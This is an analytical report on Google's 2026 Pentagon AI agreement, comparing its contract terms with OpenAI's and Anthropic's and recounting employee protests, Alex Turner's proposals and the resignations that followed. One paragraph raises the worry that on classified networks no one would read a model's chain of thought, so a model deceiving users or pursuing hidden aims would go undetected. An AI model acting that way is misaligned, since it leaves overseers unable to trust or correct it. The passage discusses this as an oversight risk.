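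The filter comparison is the less certain of the two. OpenAI's "full discretion" is the company's own description, and the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract. Google's duty to help with adjustments comes from a paraphrase, and its wording varies between outlets. If OpenAI's redacted section also lets the Pentagon request changes, the two companies' filter terms could be similar.

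Neither expert's quoted remarks compare Google with xAI, so they don't support the claim that Google's terms are the most permissive. Google's agreement is probably weaker than OpenAI's and certainly weaker than what Anthropic asked for, but how it compares with xAI's is unknown. Google's has a sentence about surveillance and weapons, while xAI's may have something better or nothing on either subject.

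### Changes since 1 May

OpenAI said in February that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Google signed eight weeks after OpenAI published its March wording, yet no reported clause in Google's agreement mentions purchased data or excludes the NSA. Nobody has explained whether the Pentagon declined to extend those terms or Google did not insist on them.

The suppliers' terms on permitted purpose were already nearly the same by then. Administration officials told Axios in February that Google and OpenAI would both have to accept "all lawful purposes", and the 1 May announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight companies. The more detailed terms seem to have differed. The Commercial Dispatch carried a report in which a person familiar with one company's agreement, without naming the company, said it called for human oversight of missions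 in which AI acts "autonomously or semi-autonomously", and for use consistent with constitutional rights. The reference to semi-autonomous missions goes beyond Google's reported wording, but it is unclear whether the language is binding.

The Miami Herald reported that some of the eight companies did not yet have formal contracts on 1 May, so some terms may still have been open.

No changes to any of these companies' terms appear to have become public between 1 May and early December. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement still reflected the company's three red lines. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that in October the BBC described Google's limits in much the same terms as the April leak. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies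 and AI principles. That describes a check before signing and doesn't show that those policies apply to the Pentagon afterwards. The companies could have amended their terms without the public knowing, since the 2025 agreements changed several times and most of the changes became public only through a lawsuit.

### What the differences change for the Pentagon

The differences between Google's and OpenAI's terms on autonomous weapons hardly affect what the Pentagon may do. Under both contracts, the Pentagon's own policy determines whether it may use the company's AI in the radar-hunting drone. Anthropic's prohibition would have ruled out using Claude in it, at least if nobody could stop the drone after launch.

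OpenAI's stricter surveillance terms limit the use of ChatGPT more than they limit the Pentagon. If the plain reading of the March amendment is right, the unit with the million phones may not use ChatGPT to profile their owners. But Gemini and Grok are due to be available on the same classified networks, and Google's terms only advise against such profiling. The unit could switch models, so the most permissive contract sets the limit for the Pentagon as a whole. OpenAI's ban would still have some effect if ChatGPT were much better at the task, or if an official had to explain in writing why the unit had changed models.

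This weakens any defence of Google's terms based on stricter terms elsewhere. If Google had obtained OpenAI's wording on purchased data, the unit would still have had Grok, whose terms might or might not allow the project, and whatever the remaining suppliers offered. A firm clause therefore has more effect when more suppliers have one. Tillipman calls the reliance on such clauses "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". This dependence on other suppliers' terms is one reason to agree with her, since a statute would cover every model.

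The differences affect what each company can truthfully say, but the companies' statements hardly reflect them. Google and OpenAI both told Axios that they oppose autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as if they had the same protections. Evans said that OpenAI's agreement allows "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but the published clause forbids this only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI could claim a binding limit on domestic surveillance, while Google, on the wording reported so far, could claim only a statement, not binding on the Pentagon, that such surveillance should not happen.

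## Whether a company should refuse classified work

The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai on 27 April 2026 wanted him to refuse all classified work, whatever the contract terms. Their demand went well beyond the position of Anthropic, which objected to only two uses and had put Claude on classified networks before any rival deployed its models there.

### The letter and its signers

Google employees who signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes them as saying that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses. Euronews' *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use*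 (2026) reported that they named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but said their concern "extends beyond" those two. They concluded that refusing all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with such harms.

The number of signatures rose over about a week. The Next Web reported more than 560 in one article and more than 580 in another. *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), an AFP report of 27 April published in The Peninsula, put the number at more than 600. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total was around 1,000 by early May.

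More than 20 of the signers were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The rest came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and most worked with Google's AI systems. Alphabet employs well over 100,000 people, so even 1,000 signers would be less than 1% of the staff. The signers were probably a much larger share of the people who build Gemini, though nobody has published a breakdown. When about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, TechSpot reported that they made up about 5% of the unit, which implies that DeepMind had around 4,000 employees.

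### From secrecy to refusal

Set out in steps, the argument in the published parts of the letter runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems make mistakes and can concentrate power, so some military uses would do serious harm.
2. Google can't see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network.
3. Google can't rely on limits that it can't check.
4. Google should accept nothing less than a guarantee that it will have no part in such harm.
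5. So Google should refuse all classified work.

None of the published excerpts states outright that Google needs a guarantee, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Google has not disputed that AI makes mistakes. The signers are also broadly right about what the company can see, since Google cannot read what users type on an isolated system. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser said in a statement that AFP quoted. In 2018, Google cited the absence of classified material to reassure its own staff. When they objected to Project Maven, it replied that the contract was only a test and covered non-classified images, according to Fortune (2018).

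The claim about limits is too strong. People often rely on limits they can't check themselves if someone they trust can check them. Google could do the same if an auditor with a security clearance read samples of the Pentagon's logs. But no reported clause of the April agreement provides for an auditor, and the named limits probably don't bind the Pentagon anyway, so the letter's argument is much stronger against this contract than against classified work in general. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who campaigned hardest against the deal, signed the letter even though he doubted its central demand. He writes in a footnote to *Why I left Google DeepMind* that refusing all classified contracts wasn't the right line but was better than having no line.

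Turner also worries that secrecy would make it harder to catch a model misbehaving. A model like Gemini can write out its reasoning in a "chain of thought" before it answers, and developers read this to check whether the model is deceiving its users or pursuing some aim of its own. Google's specialists couldn't read it on an isolated military network, and Turner expects that by default nobody else with the right training would. A model with harmful aims would then have access to powerful decision-makers under weak oversight. Turner hopes the military will build up its own expertise, with help from the government's AI testing centre, rather than have Google engineers read military secrets. This too is a reason to attach conditions to classified work and doesn't require refusing it.

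The demand for a guarantee is the weakest part of the argument. No supplier of trucks or computers can guarantee that an army will never misuse them. Refusing classified work would not have given Google a guarantee either. Pentagon staff would still have had Gemini on unclassified networks, and the Israeli contractor that allegedly asked for help spotting soldiers in aerial video was using an ordinary commercial account. Google could have been certain only by ending all sales to armed forces and their contractors.

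The signers could reasonably answer that refusal would at least remove the risk where misuse is hardest to detect. But the question then becomes how much risk to accept, which also depends on the benefits of classified work. Refusal would keep Gemini from targeting staff, but also from a military translator or a medic treating nerve agent poisoning.

### The case for supplying the Pentagon

Google's main defence came from Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, in a memo to staff on 28 April. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days and thought it important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. In the published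 lines, Walker defended working with armed forces but not the wording "any lawful government purpose".

His argument that democracies benefit from such work has support even from Amodei, who refused the Pentagon's terms. In his statement of refusal, Amodei described defending democracies with AI as a matter of "existential importance", and he listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the work Claude was already doing. If Amodei is right, a rule against all classified work would hinder that defence, because much of the work has to be secret.

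Turner replies that even if democracies will lose to authoritarian states unless they adopt advanced military AI, Google doesn't have to give the Pentagon everything it asks for. Google could supply the uses it approves of and withhold the others. His own draft terms, for example, allowed missile defence. This is a good answer to Walker, but it works equally well against the letter, which would have ruled out missile defence too.

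Google's defenders can also argue that refusing would achieve nothing. As Nolan points out, Google can argue that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google's earlier withdrawal from Maven supports this argument, because the project continued under Palantir, as The Decoder notes.

Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did, but he thinks Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. If each company accepts the replacement argument that others will supply the Pentagon anyway, all of them will supply it, even if every one of them would have preferred that none did. A coalition could prevent that, but it was far more plausible in February, when Anthropic was holding out and OpenAI hadn't signed, than on 27 April. By then, the main effect of a refusal would have been to keep Google itself out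 of the work. The signers asked for that, and someone who thinks it wrong to take part in a harm won't be persuaded to join in because others will do it instead.

The argument from defence also fits badly with the argument from replacement. If the country's security depends on Gemini, a refusal by Google would have mattered a great deal, but it hardly depends on Gemini if ChatGPT and Grok can do the same work. The Pentagon wants several working models, which partly reconciles the two arguments, because a spare supplier adds some security without being essential.

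Walker called the remaining benefit "staying engaged with governments", according to The Verge Today. A supplier can warn officials about a model's weaknesses, and Google's 2025 contract provides for briefings and joint exercises where it could do so. OpenAI had some success of this kind when it got the Pentagon to drop the phrase "minimal refusal rates". But Anthropic had a larger presence on classified networks than any rival, and the Pentagon still removed it when it would not give up two limits.

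Demis Hassabis has made a similar case for staying inside Google. He told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" to help decide safety questions. Turner quotes this remark and asks what the seat has achieved. Turner says that staff with ethical concerns won no binding concession in the agreement and that its terms were close to the worst he had imagined, though he allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Somebody at Google did propose language on surveillance and weapons, and Turner heard that one senior person was working hard to stop the deal. Such influence is hard to see from outside, but a non-binding sentence is a modest result.

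Refusal also carried a commercial risk. The designation of Anthropic spread through notices such as *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), in which General Atomics, a large military contractor, told its suppliers in April that Anthropic's products had to be removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and that the restriction covered all defence industry contracts. Google sells cloud services to far more companies than Anthropic did, so a similar notice about Google could have cost it much more. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner himself listed Google's large share of government contracts and its antitrust cases among the reasons he expected it to give in.

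Still, declining to extend an existing service to classified networks would have been a milder step than Anthropic's, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened Google. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic and was still among the eight companies in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement. Publicly opposing the designation evidently didn't rule a supplier out, though Microsoft had not refused the Pentagon's terms. Google's lawyers didn't file a brief, although Turner had urged them to. He warned them that if the threat against Anthropic went unchallenged, the government could use it in every later negotiation with Google.

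### What employees tried before the signing

The letter to Pichai came at the end of two months of appeals.

| Date | What employees did | How many | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Publicly urged Google to support Anthropic's red lines | More than 900 | Google filed no brief for Anthropic |
| Late February | Petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | About 250 | Dean later signed a brief for Anthropic in his own name |
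| 9 March | Signed that brief | 18 from DeepMind | Some Pentagon officials grew warier of Google |
| 27 April | Wrote to Pichai | 560, rising to about 1,000 | Google signed the agreement the same day |
| May | Began a bid for a union at DeepMind in the UK | Not clear | Not clear |

Turner thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but that a few people who were hard to replace could change Pichai's mind. He preferred one person to several, because Google could split a group by offering its senior members large retention bonuses. Once a few had accepted, he reasoned, the others would no longer believe that their resignations would achieve anything.

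He chose Dean, who co-led the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In February Dean had also written publicly that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment". Turner organised a petition to him, which collected about 250 names from DeepMind and Google Research in a day or two. Transformer reported more than 100, possibly from an earlier count. On 9 March Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic, breaking Google's public silence on the dispute.

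The brief had no measurable effect on Google's management, but The New York Times reported later that month that the Google signatures had added to some officials' fears that the company might back out of military work again. Turner, who recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signers, thinks this made the Pentagon hesitate. If it did, the hesitation lasted a few weeks at most. The signatures may also have led the Pentagon to seek stricter terms, since a customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw has more reason to insist on a clause denying the supplier a veto, but no reporting confirms this.

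On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and brought the 25-page framework that he later sent to Hassabis. Besides contract language, it contained a plan for Google's own decisions:

- The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise Pichai on government contracts.
- Google Cloud, which profits from such contracts, would hold two of the seven seats, and members would sit out reviews of their own deals.
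- The body could delay a deal by at most ten days.
- If Pichai overrode its advice, a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that he had.
- Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches that remained unresolved.

Under this plan, Pichai could still have signed any agreement he liked, but it would have been hard to do so quietly. Turner suggested that Dean head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner won't describe the rest of the conversation. Hassabis had named two senior policy staff to assess the framework. In April, one of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months.

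Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris in February, he spoke to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons and chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association. By Turner's account, the association promised to poll its members but never did, and Russell issued no statement. The association's interim director told Turner that it could not act before the deadline the Pentagon had given Anthropic. The deadline explains the association's inaction only for the first few days, since Google didn't sign for another two months.

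Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to resign, because otherwise the agreement would contain at least one binding limit. That follows only if Dean had as much power as Turner believed. Dean might have threatened to resign and still failed to get binding limits, because the Pentagon would not accept them and Pichai wanted the deal anyway. No public evidence shows whether Dean made such a threat.

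### The resignations

Google did not announce the deal to its staff. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said many colleagues still didn't know about it a week later, and called the lack of openness "pretty indicting".

Turner left on 9 June without another job. When he published his essay on 15 July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass". He was due to work out his notice between mid-June and August.

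Dean left in August, more than three months after the signing, when a threat to leave could no longer have stopped it. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported his exit alongside the reorganisation in which Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind, and said that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. Turner updated his essay to say that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. The fall in the share price somewhat supports Turner's view that a few people matter a great deal to Google's value, although investors were reacting at least partly to the news about Hassabis.

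Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, who had written in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work at DeepMind, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified uses, according to EconoTimes. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left on 20 October after three years. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had stopped working the day after the agreement became known, using sick leave and holiday.

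Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on routing electricity more efficiently, left partly because of the Pentagon agreement. She also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel, and she wrote in her farewell letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society would "definitely be a net evil". In April she had told Bloomberg that Google responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust its leadership, "but it's all left very broad".

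Google told the BBC that it gives employees channels for raising concerns. Turner had used such channels, going as high as DeepMind's chief executive, but never received an assessment of his proposal. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. By early December, four publicly named people had resigned in connection with the agreement, and no change in its terms appeared to have followed.

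### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

The April 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many signatures as the petition against Maven, and current and former employees offer several reasons for the difference.

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' position, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. This probably explains the caution of ordinary software engineers better than the caution of Gemini's leading researchers, whom rival companies were eager to hire. Turner says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

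Organising had also become harder after Google cracked down on internal forums and protests. Staff have since claimed that they are not allowed to discuss certain sensitive subjects on the forums, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. The union bid was one response, and *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to form the first union at a leading AI company. A recognised union would let employees bargain without relying on Google's own message boards.

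The letter also came late. In 2018 staff knew about an existing contract and had roughly two months to protest before Google decided not to renew it. In 2026 Bloomberg reported the letter shortly after noon in Washington, when the agreement's text was almost certainly settled, and Google signed at 4 p.m. that day. This explains why the letter had no effect, but it doesn't explain why two months of earlier appeals also failed.

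Google probably acted differently in 2026 because its leaders wanted different things than they had in 2018. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, so Google could calm its staff by giving up little revenue. By April 2026, Google had removed its bans on weapons and surveillance, DeepMind's managers had told employees to expect more national security work, and the Pentagon had shown how it treated a supplier that resisted. Competition from rivals explains less of the change than it seems to, because another company could also replace Google in 2018, and one took over the Maven work.

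OpenAI faced the same Pentagon and job market as Google, and its experience suggests that pressure could still win concessions in 2026. Its deal provoked objections from staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation, and within days the company had obtained firmer wording on surveillance. OpenAI had announced the agreement and published part of the text, so customers knew about it and critics could attack specific sentences. Google announced nothing, and its agreement attracted much less attention. The DeepMind researcher thought the company was hoping that people had "moved on" after the anger at OpenAI. The researcher no longer expected to stop the deal, and wanted to use the staff's remaining leverage to get a commitment to more transparency.
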